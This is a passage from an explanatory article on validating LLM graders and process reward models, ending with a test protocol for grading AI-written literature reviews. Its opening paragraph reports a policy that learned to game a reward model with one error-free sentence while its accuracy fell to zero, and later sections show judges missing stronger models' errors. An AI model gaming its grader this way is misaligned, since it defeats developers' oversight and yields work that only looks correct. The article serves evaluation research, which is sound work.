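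A policy trained on the scores of one of the 7-billion-parameter PRMs learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The PRM gave this sentence full marks because it contains no error, and the policy's accuracy fell to zero. Rephrasing would not have exposed this behaviour, but a developer can look for it in any domain by training a small policy on the grader's scores and reading what it writes.

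### Testing on stronger models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judge mentioned earlier was one of these models, Qwen2.5-72B. On mathematics problems, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap isn't just due to the strong model's errors coming from harder problems.

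Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so nothing later looks wrong. That study used verdicts on whole solutions, but Hard2Verify shows a similar pattern for steps. All three graders compared there caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions, more easily than errors by the other two.

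A stronger model can therefore produce almost as many undetected errors as a weaker one. Suppose the weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong and the strong one gets 20 wrong. At the rejection rates above, the judge accepts about 19 wrong solutions from the weak model and 17 from the strong one.

The test requires solutions already known to be wrong, so without an answer key, experts must identify errors or someone must plant them. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They treat the decline during training as a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer, because the main evidence comes from judges that had no reference answer and were studied outside training.

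### Waiting for the outcome

Some open questions eventually get an answer, such as whether a forecast will come true or whether another laboratory can reproduce an experiment's result. A developer can have a grader score the reasoning now, store the scores, and compare them with the results later. The questions must be new, because the outcome of an old one might be in the grader's training data.

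The comparison needs many cases, since sound reasoning often leads to a wrong forecast and poor reasoning to a right one. Suppose 70% of the forecasts that pass the grader come true, compared with 55% of those that fail. Detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 160 forecasts in each group. If the forecasts concern ten-year mortgage costs, the developer will probably have replaced both the grader and the policy before the results arrive. Questions that resolve within weeks are more practical, but a grader that does well on them may not do well on long-term ones.

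A grader can also predict outcomes without assessing the steps. If surprising findings fail to replicate more often than unsurprising ones, a grader that gives low scores to every argument for a surprising finding will appear to work. To check for this, the developer can run a second grader that is given only the conclusion. If it predicts the outcomes equally well, the test gives no evidence that scoring the steps improves the predictions.

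### A protocol for literature reviews

Suppose a library association wants to grade AI-written literature reviews, such as the one that compared nine studies of Sunday opening. It first defines a passing step as one that the studies and the earlier steps support. Then, before seeing any results, it finalizes the grader's instructions and decides which results would count against the grader.

The association collects 60 reviews from the model it plans to use. Two specialists who have read the studies label every step independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They record separately whether the cited study supports the step and whether the step is consistent with all the studies. If they still disagree about a step after discussing it, the association reports that step separately instead of counting the grader's verdict as right or wrong.

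Next, the association copies passages that the specialists accepted and puts one error in each copy. It reverses a result, changes a number, turns a correlation into a cause, deletes a limitation, or removes a study that contradicts the conclusion. Twenty copies for each type of error would be too few. If the grader caught 14 of 20, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow that range to about 60% to 78%.

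| Test | Result that counts against the grader |
|---|---|
| Specialists' labels | After correcting for chance, the grader agrees with the specialists less than they agree with each other |
| Planted errors | For any type of error, it flags the affected step less than 50 percentage points more often than the same step in the original |
| Swapped studies | It passes nearly as many steps when the association replaces the studies with ones on another subject |
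| Rephrasing | Its verdicts change more often than when it grades the same text twice |
| Stronger model | It misses clearly more of the errors that specialists find in a newer model's reviews |
| Training a small policy | Its scores rise, but specialists who don't know which reviews came later see no improvement |
| Later studies | Conclusions whose steps passed hold up no more often than those whose steps failed |

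The 50-point limit is a choice, and an association that plans to act on reviews without reading them should set it higher. The last test may take years, so the association would have to either wait for the results or start using the grader without them.

A grader that fails on one row may still be useful. If it catches reversed results and altered numbers but misses removed studies, the association can use it to check what a review says about each study. A specialist would still need to search for missing studies before anyone relied on the conclusion that Sunday opening raises visits only where the shops are open.
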